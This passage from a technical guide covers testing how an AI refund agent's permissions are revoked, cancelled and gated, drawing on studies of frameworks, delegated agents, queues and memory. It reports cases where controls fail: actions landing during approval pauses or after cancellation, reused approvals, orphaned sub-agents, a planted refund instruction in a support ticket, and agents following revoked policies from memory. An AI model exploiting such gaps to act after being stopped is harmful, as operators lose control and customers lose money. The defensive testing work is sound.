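Rejecting an action stops one proposed refund. If the supervisor rejects a £150 refund for a lamp, the agent may still refund £40 for a broken vase. Cancelling a run stops everything the agent has left to do on one complaint, including its email to the customer. Revoking a standing permission removes the agent's access to issue_refund in all its runs, but the agent can still read orders and send email. The tester has to know which of these the operator meant. An email sent a minute later is a failure if the operator cancelled the run, but correct if she only revoked the refund permission.

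### Five moments to withdraw permission

The result depends on how far a refund has got when the operator acts, so the tester tries each stage separately.

| Moment | Situation in the shop | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | The model has not yet called issue_refund. | The gate refuses the call when it comes. |
| After the gate's check, before the effect | The gate has permitted a £40 refund, but the payment service has not acted on it. | The payment service refuses it, or the tester counts it as a late refund. |
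| During execution | The payment service is processing the refund. | The ledger shows one payment or none, and the harness does not retry. |
| While an approval is pending | A £150 refund is waiting for the supervisor. | Her later "yes" moves no money. |
| On resumption | The harness saved a paused run before the withdrawal and resumes it afterwards. | The gate applies the current permissions. |

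The second and third moments may last only milliseconds, so nobody can withdraw the permission by hand in time. A test version of the payment adapter can wait at the chosen point until the test program has withdrawn the permission. The control run waits just as long without a withdrawal, and its refund has to go through. If it doesn't, the wait itself may have stopped the refund, for instance by causing a timeout.

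A fence is a barrier at the service that carries out an action, such as a payment service issuing a refund. Once the fence is up, the service rejects work under a withdrawn permission. Without a fence, the payment service can't reject a refund that the gate has already permitted.

### How many refunds can follow a withdrawal

The tester measures the revocation delay, which is the time from the operator's instruction to withdraw permission until no further effect can rely on that permission. The tester also uses the payment ledger to count the effects that commit after the instruction, and measures how much legitimate work the withdrawal wrongly stops.

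The time of the last refund that succeeds after permission is withdrawn gives only a minimum for the revocation delay, because the agent may have run out of refunds to make. The test program should therefore keep submitting small refunds at a steady rate until well after they stop succeeding.

A short calculation shows when that is. Suppose the agent issues r refund calls a second across all its runs. The instruction takes up to d seconds to reach the service that stores permissions, and the gate uses its own copy of the permissions for up to c seconds before fetching a new one. In the worst case, the gate fetches a copy just before the instruction arrives and keeps permitting refunds for another c seconds. Refunds can therefore pass the gate for up to d + c seconds after the instruction. If q refunds had already passed the gate without committing, the largest number that can follow the instruction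 is:

N = r(d + c) + q

With 2 calls a second, a message delay of 3 seconds, a copy that lasts 30 seconds and 5 refunds already permitted, N is 2 × (3 + 30) + 5 = 71. If the instruction also reaches the gate within those 3 seconds and makes it discard its copy, c drops to zero and N drops to 2 × 3 + 5 = 11. The table also includes the gate from the first section, which copied the permissions once at the start of a run.

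| How the gate treats its copy | c | Most refunds after the instruction | Cost at £40 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for a ten-minute run | 600 s | 1,211 | £48,440 |
| Replaces it every 30 seconds | 30 s | 71 | £2,840 |
| Discards it on notice | 0 s | 11 | £440 |

A single trial can make the gate look better than it is. If the gate replaces its copy of the permission every 30 seconds and the operator withdraws permission at a random moment, the old copy lasts another 15 seconds on average, which allows about 41 late refunds. To test the worst case, the tester times the withdrawal to arrive just after the gate fetches a copy. A gate that discards its copy when notified of a withdrawal should still replace it every 30 seconds, because the notice might get lost.

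The formula limits the number of late refunds, but not how late they can be. If the payment service has a backlog, it could take minutes to commit the five that had already passed the gate. A fence at the payment service stops any that are still waiting when the instruction arrives there. The formula also leaves out refunds waiting for a supervisor and saved runs that carry their own copy of the permissions. These can take effect hours later, so they need separate tests.

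### Four clauses for a stop

Khan, an independent researcher, tested whether agent frameworks really stop when someone tells them to. An agent framework is a software library from which developers build harnesses, and most frameworks can pause a run for approval, resume it and cancel it. Khan first wrote down four clauses that a stop should satisfy:

- **Approval:** no gated effect of the run takes place between the pause and the person's decision.
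- **Rejection:** a rejected effect never takes place.
- **Resumption:** each effect takes place at most once.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the framework has reported the stop, no further effect of the run takes place.

All four apply at the commit point, so a refund the agent has requested but the payment service hasn't made doesn't break them. They also set no deadline for the decision, so a gate that held every refund forever would satisfy them.

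No framework formally guarantees these clauses. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and advice to developers. He therefore describes a violation as a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does, and lets each framework's maintainers decide whether it is a bug.

For each clause, Khan built the smallest workflow that could break it. He replaced the model with ordinary functions, used a log entry to represent the effect, and defined what counted as a violation before each run. The table shows the results for six frameworks. The fault in the second column appears in all five that can ask for approval before an action. The sixth, CrewAI, asks a person only after the tool has run.

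| Framework | Parallel action took effect during the approval pause | Resuming repeated an earlier effect | An effect landed after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

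### Actions that run beside a held one

Suppose the model answers a complaint with two calls in the same turn, a £150 refund and an email saying the refund is on its way. The framework pauses for the supervisor to approve or reject the refund, but the email goes out during the pause. If she then rejects the refund, the customer has already received a false promise.

This happens because frameworks run several branches of work at once, and an approval pause suspends only its own branch. To find out which effects still happen during the pause, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate and up to three effects. LangGraph runs workflows in steps, with all the branches in a step running together. All 577 effects in the same step as the gate happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 effects that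 came after the gate on its own branch.

A faster supervisor wouldn't help. When Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, the parallel action took effect in all 20 repetitions at every length. In one demonstration, the parallel action was a real web request that arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

The fault matters only if a model issues such calls together. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, 14% of GPT-4o's runs put an action that needed approval in the same turn as a harmless lookup, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek's V4-flash. Khan then chose three tasks that were likely to trigger the fault and ran each of four models 100 times on each task in LangGraph. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

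In these runs, the action took effect every time a model issued the calls together. This is weak evidence about the models, because the workflow had the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The results from the random workflows suggest that the refund will wait for approval if a developer puts the check directly before issue_refund. The email would still go out, because it needs no approval.

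Models rarely issued this combination on tasks that Khan had not written. He recorded 431 turns with tool calls on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer service. GPT-4o or Claude issued a call that would need approval in 71 of those turns, and none of the 71 also contained a harmless lookup. The models mostly gathered information first and then made changes one at a time. GPT-4o issued two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns with a call that would need approval, but Claude never did.

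The refund agent is more exposed than this suggests, because it often has to make two changes: issuing a refund and sending an email. On five tasks that each required two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o issued both in the same turn in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, the reference solutions to 45 of the 115 retail tasks also contain at least two changes.

An attacker can also cause the combination. Khan gave four models a support ticket with a planted instruction to issue a refund, 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund and some lookups in the same turn in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 of these, the refund went through during the pause. The shop's test program can request the £150 refund and the email together, then check the mail server before the supervisor answers.

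### Repeated refunds and cancelled runs

Resuming a run can repeat an action the agent has already completed. LangGraph and LangGraph.js resume by rerunning the interrupted step from the beginning, as LangGraph's documentation explains. If one step pays a £40 refund and then asks for approval of a £150 one, the framework pays the £40 again when the supervisor answers. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of finished work.

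A cancelled run can still have effects. In the Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the framework can't interrupt. Khan also tested asynchronous tools in three of those frameworks, and they stopped cleanly. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept running. An operator who clicks "cancel" can't see which kind of tool is running, so the tester should cancel a refund partway through and watch the ledger for as long as a payment could take. Timeouts, covered in a later section, failed in a similar way in some frameworks.

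Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed piece of work so that long processes can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat the earlier effect, but a parallel action still took effect during the pause, and a blocking tool still finished after cancellation. Moving the refund agent to such an engine would therefore fix only the first of these three faults.

Some evidence suggests that users run into these problems. Khan found 13 relevant reports in the public issue trackers of three frameworks: six about work repeated on resumption, two about cancellation and five about handling parallel approvals. None described an action that took effect while a person was deciding, so the evidence for that fault comes only from Khan's own tests.

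### Moving the decision outside the framework

Khan's repair is SoundGate, the separate gate process mentioned earlier. A short wrapper around each tool asks SoundGate for permission immediately before the effect. The request names the run, gives a key that identifies the effect, and states whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
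2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the repeat.
3. If someone has rejected this effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

Because cancellation comes first, it overrides a late approval. If the operator cancels a run at 14:00 and the supervisor approves its £150 refund at 14:10, the refund is not paid. The framework still runs its branches in parallel, but an action that needs approval now waits at SoundGate. When Khan sent the effects from his 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none occurred during the pause. The same was true of the 400 runs with the planted instruction.

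The choice of key determines whether the second rule works. If the wrapper creates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate can't recognise a repeated refund. If the key is only the order number and a customer returns a lamp in May and its shade in June, SoundGate refuses the second refund as a repeat. The tester should try both a repeated refund and a second legitimate refund on the same order.

Khan checked for false blocks on 20 retail tasks from τ-bench, with every change approved immediately. SoundGate released all 20 changes and added about a millisecond to each. The test is small, and because approval was immediate, it doesn't show how agents cope with a long wait.

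Khan also proved the rules for a mathematical model of SoundGate's core, then compared the model with the real program over 12 million operations and found no difference. An earlier random test had revealed a more serious fault: SoundGate could release a held effect without a decision, then release it again after an approval. Khan fixed the fault and added a test for it. Other gates could have the same fault, so the tester should count payments as well as decisions whenever a held refund arrives more than once.

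All of this depends on complete mediation, meaning that every tool call goes through the gate. SoundGate can't control a tool that a developer forgot to wrap, and the proofs cover only SoundGate's own decisions. To catch such tools, Khan restricts their network access in the operating system. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect, so the developer notices the mistake before the tool makes a payment unnoticed. Khan ran all five Python frameworks under these restrictions. Effects that don't use the network, such as changes to shared files, need separate restrictions.

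SoundGate also leaves two of the shop's problems unsolved. First, it can't recall a refund that it has released but the payment service has not yet made (the q in the formula), so the shop still needs a fence. Second, its commands only let the shop decide on single effects or cancel whole runs. To withdraw issue_refund from every run, the shop must cancel all the runs, which also stops their emails, or add a separate check of current permissions.

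### Which action the approval covers

When a run resumes, the gate has to connect a person's answer to a particular action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited how ten agent runtimes do this. Three of them, LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI, are among the six frameworks that Khan tested. In each runtime they could run, they used a stand-in for the model and tried to change the action between approval and execution.

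They were able to measure this for eight approval mechanisms:

- Three resisted every change. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones.
- One, in Google's ADK, resisted changes made through the normal way of resuming a run, but not changes to its stored data.
- Four let the action change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for instance, execute whatever arguments the saved run contains when it resumes.

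In the shop, an attacker could use the third kind of mechanism to turn a supervisor's approval of £150 for a customer into a payment to someone else. The attacker would first need access to the saved run or to the function that resumes it, which is a reason to keep both where the agent's code can't reach them.

Five mechanisms also let someone use an approval twice. Kodathala and colleagues let the approved action run, then restored the run to an earlier saved state and resumed it again, and the action ran a second time. The OpenAI Agents SDK was one of the five, although it had passed Khan's test of repeated effects. The results are compatible because Khan resumed the paused run only once. In both tests the framework relied on its record of the run, and restoring an older state removes the latest part of that record.

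Restoring an old state could undo a revocation in the same way. If the shop's saved runs include the refund permission, a run saved at 13:50 still contains it after the operator withdraws it at 14:00. The tester should approve a refund, withdraw the permission, restore the earlier state and resume the run. The ledger should show no payment. To pass this test, the gate must look up the permission outside the saved run.

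Pending approvals can also pile up, and a withdrawal has to invalidate all of them. None of the seven mechanisms the audit could measure limited the number of pending approvals, and in five runtimes a single model turn created 20 at once.

Kodathala and colleagues built their own gateway, ASU, as a reference. It stores the exact call, shows the person a description generated from that call, and executes only the stored version. Each approval can be used only once and expires. In their scripted tests, ASU stopped every attempt to change an approved action or reuse an approval. This ensures the supervisor's approval applies to the refund she saw, but that refund may no longer be appropriate by the time it is due to be paid.

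### Checking again just before the payment

An approval can become invalid even if nobody revokes it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer's agent that approves a claim for $4,800, below the $5,000 threshold for senior review. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the agent's approval no longer covers the claim.

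Their controller records the facts, rules and authority that each approval depended on. If any of these change, it invalidates the approval and decides again before the action goes out. They compared it with a version that checks each action only once. Both versions replayed 42 scripted cases, and the table shows the results.

| Result | One check | Check again before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals detected, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
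| Harmful effects, of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
| Proposed actions sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Legitimate cases held unnecessarily, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The difference in the first row follows from the design, since the simpler version can't detect a later change. The authors wrote both the cases and the rules, and they acknowledge that an ordinary gate that checked the current rules before each action could catch many of the same changes. Only three of the 15 outdated approvals were mainly about a person's authority, and the others involved matters such as new evidence or changed rules.

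The remaining harmful effect came from an action that the controller sent out while its approval was valid. The facts changed before the outside service finished the work, and the only remedy was to compensate for the effect afterwards. Even a check immediately before the action leaves this gap. To keep it small, Bhadane and colleagues require that no relevant change can enter the record after the final check and before the action goes out.

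Liu's gate HCP, from the suite of 18 attacks, checks the agent's permissions again after a person approves an action and before the action runs, so an approval that arrives after a withdrawal has no effect. But HCP keeps its record of used approvals in a single process's memory. A shop that runs several copies of its gate would need them to share this record, and the tester should send the approval to a different copy from the one that asked for it.

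Withdrawing access to data is harder than withdrawing the power to act. Liu tested revocation on real tool servers using handles, which are references that let an agent pass data on without seeing it. After Liu revoked a handle, a write that depended on it failed in all four configurations that used handles. But when the agent already knew a secret, it could still send it to a permitted destination in all four. If the shop withdraws read_order halfway through a complaint, the customer's address is already in the conversation, so the operator has to block send_email or cancel the run to keep the agent from passing it on.

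### Work that should have continued

The easiest way to prevent late refunds is to shut the agent down, but this also stops the emails to customers whose refunds have already gone through. A test that revokes the agent's refund permission should therefore give it other work to do. After the revocation, the agent should still be able to read orders and send email, and the shop's human staff should still be able to issue refunds. Each failure to do one of these counts as legitimate work wrongly stopped.

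In the replay by Bhadane and colleagues, the stricter check also raised the share of proposed actions that went to a person from 12% to 33%. The controller held one legitimate case unnecessarily. The amount had changed but stayed within the same limit, so a new check would have allowed it.

How much the gate stops depends on which changes it treats as relevant. Bhadane and colleagues tried a version that invalidated an approval after any change to the case. On five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, it made 74 new decisions and needlessly invalidated five approvals. The version that tracked only the facts behind each approval made no new decisions and invalidated no approvals needlessly. But it works only if the list of facts is complete. If the shop's gate doesn't list the paying account, a change of account will leave the old approval in force. The tester can change one recorded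 fact at a time while a £150 refund waits, and compare the changes that invalidate the approval with a list of those that should.

The last trial restores the refund permission after a withdrawal. A new £40 refund should go through at once. The £150 refund that the supervisor approved before the withdrawal should need a new decision. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, an approval that becomes invalid stays invalid even if the old conditions return. If the gate only switches the permission off and on without cancelling earlier approvals, the old approval becomes usable again, and the agent may pay a refund that the operator meant to stop.

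## Revocation across delegated agents, queues and memory

Revocation is harder to test once the refund agent has passed work to other programs. Suppose the shop adds a payout agent, which receives each permitted refund from the refund agent and puts it in a queue for the payment service. At 13:58 a £90 refund enters the queue. At 14:00 the operator suspects fraud and shuts the refund agent down. By 14:01 she knows that the issuer has revoked the refund agent's token (the credential that proves its permission), the agent's process has exited, and the task system has acknowledged her cancellation. At 14:03 the payment service still pays the queued £90 refund.

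All three observations can be correct, but Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* how little each one proves. The table applies their analysis to the shop.

| Observation | What it proves | Why the £90 can still go out |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer revoked the token. | The issuer no longer accepts that token. | The payout agent has its own token, and the queue accepted the refund before 14:00. |
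| The process exited. | One program on one machine has stopped. | The refund is no longer in that program. |
| The task system acknowledged the cancellation. | It received the request and may have tried to act on it. | The task system doesn't control work that has already moved on. |

In the single-run tests, actions took effect after cancellation because a framework failed to stop its own tools. With delegated agents, queues and memory, this can happen even when every component works as designed. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted.

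### The cut, the fences and the messages in between

Zhu and Wang call a withdrawn permission quiescent when it can't lead to any new effect and the services have accounted for every earlier effect that was still open. Other work may continue. Quiescence doesn't reverse payments already made, so recovering that money is a separate task.

Their procedure begins with a cut, a single entry in the ledger that stores permissions. If the refund agent works under version 7 of its permission, the cut retires version 7, and from then on nobody can issue or delegate anything under it. The same entry fixes two lists: the agents and services that version 7 could reach, and the messages already sent between them under version 7. The cut alone does not stop the £90 refund, which was already authorised and is waiting in the queue.

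Each service that can cause an effect then installs its own fence. The payment service records the fence in the same ordered log as the refunds it accepts. Suppose it accepts a £45 refund at entry 311, installs the fence at entry 312, and then receives the £90 refund. It pays the £45 and issues a receipt showing that this refund came before the fence, but it refuses the £90. Since one log records the order, nobody has to compare clocks on different machines.

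A refund can also be on its way between two services. Suppose the payout agent finds no outgoing messages and then sends one, while the queue finds no incoming messages just before that one arrives. Both reports were true, yet a refund is still moving. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message its own identifier and require exactly one final outcome for each. Either the receiver accepts it and becomes responsible for the refund, or a fence refuses it, or it expires under a deadline that some service enforces. The withdrawal is complete only if these three sets of identifiers are equal:

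messages sent = messages listed at the cut = messages with a final outcome

Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one counted twice would cancel out.

The check has three possible results:

- **Quiescent:** every listed service has its fence, and every refund and message has an acceptable outcome.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows live work, such as a refund still in the queue, or an effect accepted after a fence.
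- **Indeterminate:** evidence is missing or contradictory, and none of it shows live work.

If one service reports a live refund and another reports nothing, the result is "not quiescent", because the missing report can't change the fact that a refund is live. Waiting longer never changes either of the last two results to the first.

### Testing for late effects

Zhu and Wang wrote 17 test cases for a program that follows this procedure. In the main comparison, a separate worker process schedules an effect before anyone intervenes. The test program then cancels the work, and the worker acknowledges the cancellation before it attempts the effect. Only the operator's other measures vary across the comparison.

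| Measures taken | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and a cut, no fence | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | 0 of 2 |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 0 of 1 |
| Cut and fence, with a process still holding the old state | 0 of 1 |

The cut was present in both the second and third rows, so they show that the fence stopped the effect. The last two rows test whether the fence survives a restart and whether a process can get past it with an old copy of the permissions. Other cases left a fence out or included a service that supplied no evidence, and the program correctly labeled these indeterminate.

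All 17 cases gave the outcome that Zhu and Wang had registered. A separately written checker agreed on all 17 and rejected all 44 traces that Zhu and Wang had altered. They recalculated the checksums after each alteration, so the checker had to find the actual fault, such as a message dated after the cut.

The tests used no real providers. The effects were harmless records on one machine, and service names in the test cases were only labels. Zhu and Wang also designed the procedure, the cases and the checker, so the results show that their program follows its own rules. A real payment service might offer no fence. The procedure also relies on complete mediation and a complete list of services, and the shop still has to test both.

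### Withdrawing one delegation

Sometimes the operator wants to withdraw a single delegation and leave the rest of the system working. Suppose the payout agent also serves a returns agent, which handles goods sent back to the warehouse. It passes foreign payments to a transfer agent that belongs to another company. This gives a graph with five nodes and five links:

- shop → refund agent
- shop → returns agent
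- refund agent → payout agent
- returns agent → payout agent
- payout agent → transfer agent

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws a link. If G is the graph, e is the link, and reach(G) is the set of nodes that one can reach from the shop by following the arrows, then:

lost(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

The symbol ∖ means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every route to it used the withdrawn link.

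| Withdrawn link | Nodes still reachable | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| refund agent → payout agent | All five | None |
| shop → refund agent | Shop, returns, payout, transfer | Refund agent |
| payout agent → transfer agent | Shop, refund, returns, payout | Transfer agent |
| Both links into the payout agent | Shop, refund, returns | Payout and transfer agents |

In the first row, the payout agent keeps its authority because the returns agent still delegates to it. A simpler system might remove the payout agent and everything below it, wrongly stopping two agents and the warehouse's refunds. VERA calls this over-revocation.

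Under-revocation is the opposite error. Suppose the returns agent did not exist, so the only route to the payout agent ran through the refund agent. Withdrawing that link should stop both the payout agent and the transfer agent. But if the shop's software can track only the shop's own agents, it will stop the payout agent but not the other company's transfer agent. To test for both errors, the tester compares the agents that lost authority with the set from the formula. Any extra agents are over-revocations, and any missing ones are under-revocations.

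The last row of the table needs its own test. If the software handles the two withdrawals separately, it calculates the effect of each with the other link still in place, and both results show that nobody loses authority. Combining these two empty results leaves the payout and transfer agents running. The software has to remove both links from the graph before it calculates who still has authority.

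In the workflows that Liu and colleagues built with LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input contained a shared agent, meaning one with more than one source of authority. They ran each combination 20 times. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had another source of authority after one was withdrawn. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all 320, whereas the simpler method would have removed it. Liu and colleagues chose the workflows themselves, so these counts don't measure how often deployed systems share agents.

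The formula also assumes that any one route is enough. If the shop required both the refund agent and the returns agent to authorise the payout agent, losing either authorisation should stop the payout agent, and the first row of the table would be wrong. VERA doesn't cover how notice of a withdrawal reaches each service.

An agent that keeps its authority may still hold work that relied on a withdrawn permission. The payout agent may continue to serve the returns agent, but the £90 refund came from the refund agent. Zhu and Wang record which authority each piece of work relies on. The £90 refund can go ahead only if the system makes a new decision on it under the returns agent's current authority. Changing only the refund's label would leave the withdrawn permission in effect under another agent's name. The tester should therefore queue one refund from each agent, withdraw the refund agent's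 link, and check that only the returns agent's refund is paid.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

An agent can also start sub-agents. If the payout agent starts one for each batch of refunds and the operator then stops the payout agent, the sub-agents may keep running with no one in charge of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop order also stops its sub-agents. The report adds that a revocation in the middle of a task must interrupt the delegated agents, because a check at the start of the task won't catch it.

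Recursive shutdown depends on the supervising agent working properly, because it can't send the order if it crashes. Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting each sub-agent's lifespan, the number running at once, and the number of requests they may make. With at most four sub-agents, two refunds a minute each and a ten-minute lifespan, abandoned sub-agents could issue no more than 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 refunds. These limits are recommendations rather than test results, so the shop has to check them itself.

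In one run, the tester shuts down the payout agent in an orderly way, and its sub-agents should stop at once. In another, the tester kills the agent's process, and the sub-agents should stop by the end of their lifespan, without extending it or starting replacements. A third run includes a sub-agent that also works for the returns agent. An order to stop everything below the payout agent would stop that sub-agent too, which is another case of VERA's over-revocation.

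### What an acknowledgement can establish

A large system may have many gateways, each with its own copy of the permissions. A revocation then passes through several components, and each may return a success message. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides this path into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer recorded the revocation. | Whether any message will leave |
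| C1 | The sender put the message in its queue. | Whether it will arrive |
| C2 | The receiver acknowledged it. | Whether the receiver has stored it |
| C3 | The receiver checked and stored it. | Whether the gateways know |
| C4 | Every listed gateway applied it and returned a receipt. | Whether any effect still took place |
| C5 | No effect took place through any listed gateway during the observation period. | Gateways, calls and times outside the test |

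Only C0, C4 and C5 together count as completion. A gateway's own receipt shows only that this gateway has applied the revocation. Records that end at C3 cannot show whether the revocation is complete, because they look the same whether the gateways later apply it or never receive it.

Liu and colleagues tested revocation with eight gateways on a network of 16 machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. In the fault condition, a network rule stopped one receiver from contacting its four gateways but left everything else working. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation. Of the 225 calls that followed, 112 went to its gateways, and all 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in 30 more on a second set of machines. No calls took effect when the connection worked, or after the researchers restored it.

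The experiment shows that a revocation can be acknowledged and stored and still leave half the gateways open. The figure of 112 out of 225 isn't an estimate of how often revocations fail, because the researchers chose beforehand which calls went to which gateway.

Another test ran a live agent, based on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, on ten file and database tasks. The agent's permission was revoked just after its first tool call, in 20 runs for each condition. When the gateways applied the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls, and all were denied. When the receiver had stored the revocation but the gateways had not applied it, the agent made 344 further calls. All were allowed, and they caused 145 effects. The agent was free to react to refusals, so the two totals are not a matched comparison. The agent was also weak, completing its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, which included 20 without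 a revocation.

Liu and colleagues applied three definitions of completion to eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating storage at the receiver as completion gave seven false completions. Waiting for every gateway's receipt still gave five, because some effects had already happened, some effect records were missing, or the observation period hadn't ended. Their full definition gave none. They made this comparison afterwards, on fault cases they had designed, so it is more useful for explaining the errors than for estimating how often they occur.

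The monitor also keeps a violation on record when a late receipt arrives, so the £90 payment at 14:03 still counts as a violation after the gateway's confirmation at 14:05.

A second delivery route may not repair a missed revocation. Liu and colleagues tried a system in which receivers could also ask the sender for pending messages. Receivers could retrieve messages still waiting at the sender, but not those they had already acknowledged, because these counted as delivered and were no longer pending. The shop's repair process should therefore start when a gateway's receipt is missing, whatever the delivery status.

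### Withdrawn policies in an agent's memory

Many agents store facts from earlier conversations and search them later. Suppose the shop used to refund broken lamps without a photograph but now requires one. The agent's memory may contain both policies. If the agent follows the old one and tries to refund £40, the gate allows the refund because it checks the amount and the account but has no information about photographs.

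In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems. Some of these mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history. None of the five enforced every withdrawal. In some cases the system never recorded the withdrawal. In others it hid the mark from the application, or returned the withdrawn fact even though the mark was visible.

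The main experiment used nine models and nine scenarios, such as a rule about exporting personal data. In two configurations, an ordinary search returned the old policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. One was a system's default, and in the other the researchers had switched off a filter that was on by default. Across both, agents chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). Telling the models to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which fact was outdated. A filter that withheld records marked as outdated lowered the rate to zero.

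Shen and colleagues then gave the agents decoy tools, including a file reader, a command line and a way to send data out. They ran each of four scenarios ten times with each of the nine models, for 360 runs under each of four defence conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which each danger signal appeared.

| Defence | Dangerous tool used | Secret read | Secret leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
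| None | 17.2% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Filter on marked records | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Check for marked or contradicted records | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Guardrail at the tool only | 17.2% | 5.0% | 1.9% |

The two middle defences act before the agent reads its memory, and both reduced every signal. The guardrail at the tool left the first two signals unchanged, and the difference in the last column is only two runs.

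Shen and colleagues' conclusion that the memory read is where containment works is too broad for safety gates in general. Their guardrail refused only dangerous shell commands, which it did in nine of 360 runs, and the old policies led agents to other kinds of harmful action. A gate that checks every refund against the current £100 limit will hold a £400 refund whatever the agent remembers. Filtering the memory matters most for rules the gate can't check, such as the one about photographs.

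The agent's own notes can also preserve the old policy. After refunding a lamp without a photograph, the agent might record that such refunds are allowed. This note is new, so a filter that removes the old policy leaves it in place. When Shen and colleagues saved such decisions directly as records, later agents chose the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs even with the filter on. When they instead added the notes through one memory system's ordinary process, the system kept only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as outdated. Later agents then chose the unsafe action in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

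A second agent that reads the same memory is a poor check on the first. In another experiment, a reviewing agent asked its own question about the policy without seeing the first agent's decision. In the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer also chose it 341 times. With the filter on every agent's reads, neither agent chose it in any of 810 runs. A shop that uses a language model to review refunds should therefore also filter what the reviewer reads from memory, or give the reviewer the current policy directly.

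### A test procedure

The shop can combine these tests into one procedure in a test environment.

1. List everything that the refund agent's permission can reach, including delegated agents, their tokens, queues, scheduled jobs, gateways and memory.
2. Place a refund of a different amount at each point: with the payout agent, in the queue, on its way between the two, at the payment service, and in a scheduled job. Add one refund from the returns agent, which has to survive the withdrawal.
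3. Run everything once without a revocation, as a control. Every refund should go through.
4. Reset the environment and place the refunds again. Revoke the refund agent's permission, and save each acknowledgement with its time and its exact claim.
5. Check the agents against VERA's formula, then repeat the test with two links withdrawn together.
6. Repeat the revocation with faults. Kill a supervising agent, block one receiver from its gateways, and restart a service from a state saved before the revocation.
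7. Keep releasing old work until the longest queue delay, token lifetime and scheduled time have passed. Read the payment ledger throughout.
8. Ask a new agent and a reviewing agent about the changed policy, using the same memory and the first agent's notes.
9. Match every refund and message to a final outcome. Count any payment accepted after a fence as a failure, and anything without an outcome as indeterminate.

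The last step depends on what each service can supply. The table adapts Zhu and Wang's requirements to the shop and adds rows for the gateways and the memory.

| Service | Evidence to demand | What leaves the result indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | Refusal of the old token and all tokens derived from it, with a limit on how long other services may accept them | An unknown derived token |
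| Gateways | A receipt from each one for this revocation | A missing receipt |
| Delegated agents | A list of their sub-agents and outgoing messages, each with a final state | An incomplete list |
| Queue or scheduler | A fence, a log without gaps, and an outcome for every item | A gap in the log |
| Payment service | The fence's place in its log, and a receipt for each open refund it accepted before the fence | A refund with an unknown outcome |
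| Memory | Ordinary searches that return neither the old policy nor notes based on it | No way to search as the agent does |

Some services can supply none of this. Suppose the other company's transfer agent only answers "request received". It could give that answer both for a foreign refund that has been dropped and for one that will be paid tomorrow, so no test based on the answer can tell them apart. The result for that service stays indeterminate, regardless of how well the other services perform.

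The shop can still keep new refunds from reaching the transfer agent by sending them through its own adapter, with a fence inside it. For refunds already sent, Zhou and Zhang recommend querying the service about the original request and treating the money as possibly spent until it responds. They also warn that an agent may react to a timeout by splitting the refund or using another tool. The second attempt then has a different identifier, so even a service that checks for duplicates could pay the customer twice.

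## Testing the watchdog and the failure of the gate itself

In the revocation tests, an operator noticed a problem and gave an order. If nobody notices a problem, a watchdog has to stop the agent. If the gate crashes, the shop needs a rule for whether refunds continue. Testers check the watchdog and the rule by breaking one component at a time and reading the payment ledger.

### Silence, hung tools and loops

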